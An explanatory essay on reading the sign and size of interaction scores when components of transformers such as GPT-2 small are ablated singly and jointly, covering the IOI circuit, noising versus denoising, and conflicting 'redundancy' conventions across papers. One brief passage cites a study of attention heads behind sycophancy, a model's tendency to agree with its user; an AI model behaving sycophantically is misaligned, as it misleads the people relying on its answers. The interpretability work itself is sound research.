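# Reading the sign and size of interaction scores between ablated network components

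## Ablating components alone and together

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. To find out whether a part matters, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with a value that does not carry its normal information. They then run the network again and measure how far performance falls. They can also ablate two parts, singly and then together, and compare the drops in performance. If the joint drop equals the sum of the two single drops, the parts contribute independently on that measure. Any difference is an interaction, and researchers usually take it as a sign of mechanism, either that the two parts depend on each other (synergy) or that each can perform the function without the other (redundancy). This inference is less direct than it looks, and judging it requires some knowledge of the networks, the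 interventions and the arithmetic.

### The residual stream and the logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the token that comes next. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The usual way of picturing what happens on the way comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Alongside the layers runs a residual stream, which at any point is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far:

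x = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Every layer reads from this sum, computes something, and adds the result back in. A later component can remove an earlier component's output only by adding the negative of that output.

The components are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head puts weights on earlier tokens (it "attends" to them) and copies information about them to the current position. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the stream, so a single head is a natural unit to switch off. Most of the experiments on interactions use GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. "Head 9.6" is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

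After its last layer, GPT-2 converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often work with a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at a difference of 2, the right answer is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the wrong one.

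The logit difference is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If it were exactly linear, and no component read what another had written, each component would contribute a fixed amount, and ablating two together would always reduce the logit difference by the sum of their separate reductions. Real networks depart from this because later heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to what earlier ones wrote, and a normalisation step rescales the whole vector before the logits are computed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved one version of the additive case in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showing that the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it is zero when the rest of the computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range that the intervention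 covers.

### Indirect object identification

The field's standard example is a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences of this type from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names and ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations other than the two names.

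Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Normally do little of the copying; as a group, take it over when the name movers are out |
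| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same signal by another route |
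| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, where induction heads look for it |

The circuit contains both arrangements that interaction scores are meant to detect. Some heads form a chain: the name movers pick the right name only if the S-inhibition heads steer them, and the S-inhibition heads depend in turn on the duplicate-token and induction heads. Other heads seem to do the same job in parallel. It is also one of the few published circuits whose discoverers ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones, so interaction scores can be checked against those results.

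### What goes in place of the component

To ablate a head, researchers overwrite its term in the sum and let everything downstream recompute. Later heads therefore read an altered stream and may behave differently, and the measured damage includes whatever they do in response. Something has to go into the gap, and four replacement values, or ablation baselines, are in use:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
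- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on another prompt.
- Optimal ablation puts in a constant, tuned so that the network performs as well as it can without the component's information.

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated component's output with its mean over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept some of the information useful for the task, because a name repeats in every one of them.

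### Four runs and one formula

Let N be the set of components under study. A value function v assigns each subset S of N a number v(S), the network's performance when the components in S are intact and the rest of N is ablated. Wang and colleagues defined such a function for sets of heads, with the average logit difference as the performance measure. The prompts, output measure and ablation baseline stay the same for every subset, so the values are comparable. The damage from ablating component i alone is v(N) minus v(N without i).

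Scoring a pair i and j takes four runs, each of them an average over many prompts. Here they are with made-up logit differences, everything outside the pair being intact:

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both intact | 3.5 |
| Only i intact | 3.1 |
| Only j intact | 3.0 |
| Neither intact | 1.5 |

The interaction score adds the first and last of these and subtracts the middle two. If S now stands for the other components left intact,

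I(i, j | S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which in the example comes to 3.5 − 3.1 − 3.0 + 1.5 = −1.1.

The score of −1.1 can be read in two ways. First, ablating i lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and ablating j lowers it by 0.4, so ablating both would lower it by 0.9 if the components were independent. The actual drop is 2.0. The excess damage is 1.1, which is the interaction score with its sign reversed. Second, the score compares how much i adds to the logit difference with and without j. With j intact, i adds 0.5 (3.5 against 3.0); with j ablated, it adds 1.6 (3.1 against 1.5). The score is the first figure minus the second, and the same subtraction works with i and j exchanged. A negative score on performance thus means that each component adds less when the other is present, and a positive score means that each adds more. Some authors use the opposite sign.

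The formula works for both single heads and groups, in any context S. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) call the four subsets a diamond, after the shape they make in a diagram of all subsets. They evaluated all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads under mean ablation, which gave them every diamond for every pair.

### Why single ablations are not enough

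Ablating two components one at a time gives only three of the four runs. The missing run is the one with both components ablated, and its result can't be inferred from the other three.

The name movers are the best-known case. Wang and colleagues found that these three heads made the largest positive direct contributions to the output, but knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated for most of the loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from an initial 2.57. When they ablated the name movers together with the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

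Gong and colleagues also proved that the problem goes beyond noisy measurement. In simplified form, their construction is a network whose output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while a primary component is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and b does the same for a backup. While the primary component is intact, the term containing b is zero, so ablating the backup doesn't change the output, and the slope of the output with respect to b is also zero. A component with no connection to the output gives the same readings. Only ablating the primary component distinguishes the two, because the output then depends entirely on the backup and still doesn't depend on the irrelevant component. For the primary component and the backup, the output is 1 with both intact, 1 with either one ablated, and 0 with both ablated, so the interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the primary component and the irrelevant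 one, the score is 0.

Single ablations can also mislead in the other direction. If a result needs both of two components, ablating either one destroys it, so adding up the single damages counts the same loss twice. Something similar happens at the scale of the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with those from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the circuit heads alone, so the interaction score between the two groups is about +2.5. The other heads help a little when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit heads have been replaced.

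The same paper showed that the damage from ablating a set of components equals the sum of the single damages plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Three heads have four such terms, three for the pairs and one for the triple. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. Ranking heads by single ablation leaves out all of these terms.

The same difficulty arises outside GPT-2. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that report objects absent from an image. Intervening on one component at a time did not show whether the important components overlapped, cooperated or acted independently, so the paper compared their joint effect with the sum of their individual effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) characterises the interactions that single-site interventions can miss,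 and tests whether a head's effect carries over by running the two interventions that the usual procedure omits.

### Three choices behind every score

A score of −1.1 depends on the output measure, the ablation baseline and the context as well as on the two heads. The number alone doesn't show which measure, baseline or context was used.

The interaction score can depend on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities, because the two do not change proportionally. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same four runs can therefore give a score of zero in logits and a clearly negative or positive score in probabilities.

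The baseline determines which information an ablation removes. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, induction head 5.5 ranked second among all 144 heads when the replacement came from a prompt with three unrelated names. It dropped out of the top 26 when the replacement came from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. A name still repeats in the swapped prompt, so the ablation preserves most of what the head normally signals.

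The measured effect of name mover 9.9 depends heavily on context. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced its output while the rest of the network processed the real prompt, the logit difference fell by 0.29. They also ran the network on the prompt with unrelated names and inserted only this head's output from the real one. This raised the logit difference by 2.58, a change nearly nine times as large on the same prompts and the same measure. A pair's interaction score can also vary with context. Among the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied, each pair has 2⁸ = 256 possible contexts, one for every choice of which of the other eight to leave intact. Each pair therefore has 256 interaction scores, which may differ even in sign.

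## What a positive or a negative score means, and two opposite conventions

The sign of an interaction score is easiest to interpret on a task scored 1 if the network performs it and 0 if it fails. We can illustrate this with three pairs of components whose behaviour we know in advance.

In an AND pair, the network succeeds only if both components are intact. The usual example is a chain: component i writes a signal and component j passes it on, so removing either one stops the signal. In an OR pair, either component is enough by itself. In an additive pair, each component supplies half of the performance, whatever the other one does. With everything outside the pair intact, the four runs come out like this:

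| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only i intact | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only j intact | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction score** | **+1** | **−1** | **0** |
| Damage from ablating i | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damage from ablating j | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damage from ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Excess damage** | **−1** | **+1** | **0** |

Ablating both components causes a damage of 1 in every column, so the columns differ only in the single damages. These add up to 2 in the AND pair and 0 in the OR pair. Complements therefore have a joint damage below the sum of the single damages, and substitutes have one above it. This can seem backwards at first, and much of the literature reverses it.

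Heimersheim and Nanda used the same two gates to show that which components a patching experiment misses depends on whether it removes or restores information. They suggest that in real transformers, AND gates correspond to heads that depend on earlier heads, and OR gates to parallel parts such as backup heads. Backups are rarely perfect, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 0.7 of what the lost component contributed. In that case the four runs give 1 with both intact, 1 with only the main component, 0.7 with only the backup and 0 with neither, so the score is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7. If a backup is idle while the main component works, the score is the negative of the amount the backup compensates.

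Both signs appear where expected in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs made up of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head that feeds it. For each pair, they took one head's effect on the logit difference with the other head ablated and subtracted its effect with the other head intact, which gives the interaction score with its sign reversed. Every result was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so every interaction score is positive, as expected for heads that work in a chain. Backup head 10.2 has a negative score of −0.26, because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

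The rule applies only when both components help. The negative name movers lower the logit difference, and they too depend on the S-inhibition heads. Negative name mover 10.7 changes the logit difference by −1.25 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is intact, and by only −0.62 when head 8.6 is ablated, so the score is −1.25 − (−0.62) = −0.63. Substitutes also give a negative score, but these two heads are links in a chain. Their score is negative because head 8.6 strengthens a head that lowers the logit difference.

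### Converting one convention into the other

In the table above, the excess damage is always the interaction score with its sign reversed. To prove it in general, let R be the set of all components outside the pair, every one of them intact. Then

excess damage
= [v(R ∪ {i, j}) − v(R)] − [v(R ∪ {i, j}) − v(R ∪ {j})] − [v(R ∪ {i, j}) − v(R ∪ {i})]
= −v(R ∪ {i, j}) + v(R ∪ {i}) + v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R)
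= −I(i, j | R)

The fully intact run is added once and subtracted twice, which leaves one minus. Each of the other three runs also has the opposite of its sign in the interaction score. The proof holds for any four numbers, so it doesn't depend on the network. However, the joint and single damages must be measured from the same intact run, with the same prompts, output measure and ablation baseline.

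A researcher can also go in the other direction, starting with both components out and putting them back. The joint gain minus the two single gains is

[v(R ∪ {i, j}) − v(R)] − [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)] − [v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R)] = I(i, j | R)

with no change of sign. In an OR pair, each component restores the full performance by itself, so the single gains add up to 2 while the joint gain is only 1. "Less than the sum" thus indicates substitutes when the sum is one of gains, and complements when it is one of losses. Many of the mix-ups in print look like the rule for gains applied to losses.

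| Reported quantity | Relation to the interaction score I | AND pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction score on performance | I | +1 | −1 |
| Joint gain minus sum of single gains | I | +1 | −1 |
| Joint damage minus sum of single damages | −I | −1 | +1 |
| Damage from ablating j with i out, minus the same damage with i intact | −I | −1 | +1 |
| Joint damage divided by sum of single damages | 1 − I ÷ (sum of single damages) | 0.5 | no finite value |

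If the sum of the single damages is positive, a ratio below 1 means a positive interaction score and a ratio above 1 means a negative one.

Both conventions can occur in the same paper. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) describes joint ablations of a head and an MLP layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its "interaction" column gives the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. The paper notes that this is the negative of the residual term in its theory, so a reader can convert between the two by flipping the sign.

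### "Redundancy" on both sides of zero

The trouble is worse when papers use the same word for opposite signs. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) studied language models further trained on medical material. They looked for "anchors", single MLP neurons that the models' answers to exam questions depend on. Their main measure is the margin, the logit of the right option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one. In an exploratory experiment, they ablated attention heads and anchors separately and together, then subtracted the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. They interpreted a positive result as coupling and a negative one as redundancy, reasoning that the effects overlap.

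AlphaMed-8B had the largest interaction of the six models. Ablating the heads had an effect of 5.557 and ablating the anchors had an effect of 2.071, which add up to 7.628. Ablating both had an effect of 5.822, so the difference is −1.806, which Shreyas and colleagues describe as pronounced redundancy between heads and anchors. Computed from performance instead of ablation effects, the interaction score is +1.806. Ablating the anchors has an effect of 2.071 when the heads are intact, but only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 when the heads are already ablated. If the anchors were a backup for the heads, ablating them would matter more once the heads were gone. These figures are consistent with anchors that work on information supplied by the heads, but they would also result if the margin had little left to lose after the heads were ablated. Shreyas and colleagues made a single measurement per model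 and draw no conclusions from the other five values, which lie between −0.360 and +0.248.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reads the sign in the same way but bases much more on it. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The components are features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. Kendiukhov took eight triplets of features with related biological labels and ablated all seven possible combinations within each triplet, using 200 cells per condition. The effects are changes in features of the model's last layer, measured in standard deviations. For triplets from the same biological pathway, the ratio of the size of the joint effect to the sum of the three single effects averaged 0.59.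 An earlier experiment on pairs had given a median of 0.74.

Of 5,000 joint-ablation effects on last-layer features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the single-ablation effects and 0.14% were larger. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and that it has no logical gates that need several of these features at once. The second conclusion reverses the arithmetic. If a last-layer feature needed all three inputs, ablating any one of them would switch it off, so each single ablation and the joint ablation would all have an effect of 1. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum would be 1/3, or 1/2 for a gate with two inputs, so such gates would be among the 94.1%. The pattern nearly missing from the data is the OR gate, in which single ablations do little and joint ablation does a lot.

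The fall from 0.74 to 0.59, which Kendiukhov calls a deepening of redundancy, doesn't require a three-way effect either. Suppose three features each have a single effect of 1, and each pair has a ratio of 0.75, the mean for pairs within the same-pathway triplets. Each pair then falls short of its sum by 0.5. If nothing happened beyond the pairs, the joint effect of all three would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the ratio would be 0.5. The measured ratio is higher. Kendiukhov also chose the members of each triplet from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features can feed the later ones, and such a chain could explain the whole result. The ratio also uses absolute sizes, which causes separate problems that belong with the choice of output measure.

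A third example, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), studies a small transformer with 16 attention heads that recognises the sprays of particles, or jets, left by top quarks. It also takes joint damage below the sum of the single damages to indicate redundancy, because when one head is out, a similar head partly compensates. But compensation makes the single damages small, which pushes the joint damage above their sum.

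The figures for heads in the same layer look odd. The published sums imply that the damage from ablating a single head is about 1.51 for head 1 of layer 0 and 0.73 for head 2. Ablating both gives a damage of 0.732, about half that of ablating head 1 alone, which compensation between the heads would not lead us to expect. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint damage equals the weaker head's own damage to within rounding. This happens in none of the eleven pairs from different layers. One possible explanation is a bug in the code that ablated only one head when both were in the same layer. If so, the four strongest "redundancies" in the paper are not interactions.

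Other papers use "redundant" for the opposite sign. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, call inputs redundant when ablating any one of them has no effect but ablating all of them has a large one. For example, if a classifier is deciding whether a long sentence is in French, swapping one word for an English one changes nothing, because the other words still show that the sentence is French. Gong and colleagues follow this usage when they call the name movers and their eight backups a redundant module. Ablating these heads together did nearly twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone, while the damage from ablating a random set of the same size was roughly additive.

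Even when the label fits the sign, it can cover up a mixture. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, (a single author, not the group behind the IOI paper) used GPT-2's weights to work out which heads can pass information to which, and sorted them into communities. One community of 30 heads includes the five induction heads, which let the model continue a sequence it has seen before. Wang measured how much of that ability each ablation destroyed:

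| Heads ablated | Share of the ability destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1.9% |
| The remaining 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Those 24 and the previous-token head | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

The separate damages from the three groups add up to 76.2%, while removing the whole community destroys 94.7%. Wang takes the excess of 18.5 points as a sign of redundancy. In the fourth row, the previous-token head and the other 24 heads destroy 15.4% in total when removed separately and 72.9% when removed together. Their interaction score is therefore −57.5 points, which makes them strong substitutes. If those 25 heads are treated as one group and the five induction heads as another, the two groups' separate damages add up to 133.7% and their joint damage is 94.7%. Their score is +39.0 points, which makes them complements. Subtracting 39.0 from 57.5 gives the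 overall excess of 18.5 points.

That is roughly what one would expect if several heads can supply the identity of the previous token and the induction heads depend on that information. Part of the +39.0 is unavoidable, because a network cannot lose much more than all of an ability.

The terms for the other mechanism are also used inconsistently. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For two kinds of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together moved the output 1.27 to 1.48 times as far as the sum of the single-ablation effects. The paper takes this as a sign of "cross-head dependencies". "Dependency" naturally describes an AND pair, but OR pairs produce effects larger than the sum.

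### Overlapping effects and the ability to replace

These disagreements arise because people use "redundant" to mean two different things. It can mean that two ablations have overlapping effects, so the second destroys little that the first had not already destroyed. It can also mean that two components can replace each other, so the network needs only one of them. When the ablations reduce performance, overlap gives a positive interaction score and replacement gives a negative one.

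The overlap usage is defensible. If two lists share some names, the combined list is shorter than the two lengths added together, and the shared part is redundant. The damage from two ablations can overlap in the same way. The usage also helps someone who wants to disable a behaviour with as few ablations as possible, because they need to know when a second ablation would add almost nothing to the first. In Kendiukhov's triplets, ablating the third feature after the other two typically added very little, so it is correct to call that third *ablation* redundant.

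It is a mistake to infer that components are redundant because their ablations are. Kendiukhov suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the information and is sufficient by itself. If so, ablating one feature would do little harm, because the other copies would remain. In an AND pair, the ablation effects overlap completely, yet neither component can do anything alone.

The replacement usage matches ordinary engineering usage, where a redundant pump is one that keeps the water flowing when the other fails. It also suits anyone pruning a network. Either of two substitutes can be removed, but not both, whereas removing either member of an AND pair ruins the result. The drawback is that a negative score does not establish that one component replaces another. Joint damage will also exceed the sum of the separate damages if the output hardly changes until enough has gone wrong, even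 when no component has taken over from another.

Doing similar work is not enough for replacement either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied four backup heads that behave much like name movers. Each has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, and the interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size. If neither of two components does more when the other is removed, their contributions add, even if they do the same job.

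### A game built on entropies

A positive term can also mean something that no ablation has tested. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, assigns each set of heads a value, as one does for ablations, but the value is the entropy of the heads' outputs. Entropy measures how varied an output is. It is 0 if the output never changes, and the logarithm of the number of outputs if they are all different and equally frequent. Bouchaffra reduced each head's output to the positions it attended to most, recorded this on 500 school mathematics problems, and defined the interaction of a pair as

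H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j)

where H(i, j) is the entropy of the two outputs taken together. This is the mutual information of the two heads, the amount that knowing one output tells about the other. It is zero for independent outputs and can never be negative. A positive pair term here therefore means shared information. It says nothing about whether the task needs both heads, either, or neither.

The signs are also hard to follow within the paper. Its general formula subtracts the single values from the joint one, which for a pair gives *minus* the mutual information, but its formula for pairs has the opposite sign, and the paper doesn't explain the change. Bouchaffra generally describes positive interactions as synergy, but interprets both the uniformly positive pair terms in BERT, an early transformer, and the uniformly negative terms for triples of heads as evidence of high redundancy.

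The choice of sign affects which heads are pruned. Bouchaffra ranks heads by their own entropy plus half of their mutual information with each of the others, and removes the lowest. A head that shares a lot of information with the others is therefore more likely to be kept, whereas subtracting the mutual information would make it one of the first removed. Removing a fifth of GPT-2's heads by this ranking raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 28.4 to 33.4, against about 38.0 for random removal. This advantage may come from the heads' own entropies rather than from the mutual information term.

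The BERT figures suggest a further problem. Nearly every pair term is 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems in the sample. If a head's output is different on each problem, its estimated entropy is ln 500. If that is true of two heads, their estimated joint entropy is also ln 500, so their estimated mutual information is ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500. Any two heads whose outputs never repeat will get this figure, even if they are otherwise unrelated, because each head's output identifies the problem.

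### What a paper must state

The surest way to avoid confusion between the conventions is to report all four averages: with both components intact, with only one or the other intact, and with neither intact. Readers can then compute the score in either convention and see whether ablating each component alone did a lot of damage or almost none. If a paper gives only a formula, readers can interpret the sign only if the paper also states which components outside the pair were intact and whether a higher value means better performance, since a score on loss or error has the opposite sign to one on accuracy. A paper that uses a measure such as the distance between two outputs also needs to warn readers that the measure can't show whether the output got better or worse.

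Authors who use words like "synergy", "redundancy" and "superadditive" should include a one-sentence example, such as "a pair in which either component suffices would score −1". They should also say which components hurt performance when intact, as the negative name movers do.

Ratios should be reported with the raw figures behind them. Among the medical models, AFM-OpenMed has the largest ratio of interaction to expected effect, at +0.678. That is nearly three times the size of AlphaMed-8B's −0.237, but AFM-OpenMed's ratio is 0.122 divided by 0.180, while AlphaMed-8B's is −1.806 divided by 7.628. Shreyas and colleagues say the two ratios should not be compared, and readers can see why only because the paper gives the raw figures.

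## How the rest of the network changes the score

A pair of components has one interaction score for each context, so when n components are under study, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² scores. Even with only three components, each pair has two scores, and their signs can differ.

### One pair with both signs

Suppose components i and j each add 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong answer, and component k subtracts 1, much as a negative name mover does. The network succeeds if the lead is at least 1. With k ablated, either i or j is enough, so they form an OR pair. With k intact, the network needs both, so they form an AND pair.

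| | k intact | k ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Both i and j intact | 1 | 1 |
| Only i intact | 0 | 1 |
| Only j intact | 0 | 1 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction score of i and j** | **+1** | **−1** |

Components i and j do the same thing in both columns, and only the number of votes the network needs from them changes. If all three components vote for the right answer and the network needs two votes, the signs swap. The pair then scores −1 with k intact, because one more vote is enough, and +1 with k ablated.

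Subtracting the score with k ablated from the score with k intact gives the three-way interaction, which is +2 in the first example and −2 in the second. The result is the same whichever of the three components is treated as k. When the three-way interaction isn't zero, the score for any pair depends on whether the third component is intact, so reporting a single score for a pair means choosing a context. Most of the joint ablations described so far leave everything outside the pair intact. In the first example, i and j are complements under that choice, but they would be substitutes if everything were ablated and then i and j were restored.

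### Noising and denoising

Researchers commonly set up the same four runs in two ways, noising and denoising, which start from opposite prompts. In noising, also called resample ablation, they run the network on a normal ("clean") prompt and replace selected outputs with those from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the network on the corrupted prompt and replace selected outputs with those from the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an output is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the output is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

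If i and j are the only components that matter, and the braces list the ones that are intact, then

noising effect of i = v({i, j}) − v({j})
denoising effect of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The interaction score, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In an AND pair, noising i removes all of the network's performance and denoising i alone restores none of it, so the noising effect is 1 and the denoising effect is 0. In an OR pair they are 0 and 1, and in an additive pair both are 0.5. A researcher who noises components one at a time therefore finds both inputs to an AND gate and neither input to an OR gate, while one who denoises them one at a time finds the reverse.

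Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to sort edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They ran circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Removing one AND edge had about the same effect as removing two. Removing one OR edge had very little effect, and removing two additive edges had a clearly larger effect than removing one.

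The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND edges usually came from heads with different functions, as we would hope if the labels reflect mechanism. But the labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ordinary additive edges will appear only in the larger circuit and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits the same size, which reduces this mislabeling but doesn't rule it out for a particular edge.

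Denoising is also harder to interpret when components form a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron's saved output comes from a run where the head was working, so it already includes the head's contribution.

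Restoring a component's saved output is thus different from leaving the component intact while others are ablated, because an intact component recomputes its output from the input it receives from the damaged network. This difference explains several results on the IOI circuit that otherwise look contradictory.

### Each head against everything that bypasses it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the gap between noising and denoising to measure how much one component's effect depends on its surroundings. They compare a head with its bypass, which consists of everything that enters the residual stream at that layer by another route: the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. The head's output and the bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. Write Y(head, bypass) for the logit difference, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

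noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)
denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the names of the first two quantities from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that splits a cause's effect among the routes it travels. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE). It follows that

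NIE = PIE + INT

INT is the interaction score between the head and its bypass, with the same sign convention as the scores used here. If it is negative, the head adds less when its surroundings are clean, and if it is positive, the head adds more. The formula shows that a noising effect always includes INT, though researchers often treat the effect as the head's own contribution. How large INT can get depends partly on how far apart the clean and corrupted values are.

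The same paper defines a cross-interaction, xINT, for sets of ablated components. The xINT of a pair is its excess damage when everything else is clean, so the interaction score is −xINT. Both definitions are reasonable, since INT is what one adds to a denoising effect to get the noising effect, and xINT is what one adds to the sum of the single damages to get the joint damage. But a reader who misses the change of sign will get half of the results backwards. For three components, xINT has the same sign as the three-way interaction defined above, for four it has the opposite sign, and the sign keeps alternating as the sets get larger.

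Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each pair consists of a normal prompt and a corrupted one with the same template and three unrelated names. They replaced head outputs with those from the corrupted prompt and not with a mean, because no input produces the mean output, and denoising needs an actual corrupted run to start from. These are the results for eight heads:

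| Head | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | Noising effect (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
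| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Name mover 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect, because the rest of the clean network compensates for nearly 90% of the effect its output can have. Head 9.6 drops from second to 142nd. Its output strongly favours the right name when nothing else in the network does, but corrupting that output in the intact network *raises* the logit difference by 0.47.

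The heads early in the circuit show the opposite pattern. Induction head 5.5 has the second-largest noising effect in the network but almost no denoising effect, probably because its output indicates that a name has occurred before, which doesn't help in a prompt that contains neither Mary nor John. A name mover's saved output encodes the correct name itself, so it can raise that name's logit in any prompt.

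Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The noising ranking puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while the denoising ranking leaves out all of them except head 5.5. But the four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising and between 15 and 128 under noising.

How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts and the model. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, their rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names and 0.92 when it swapped the two names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with unrelated names.

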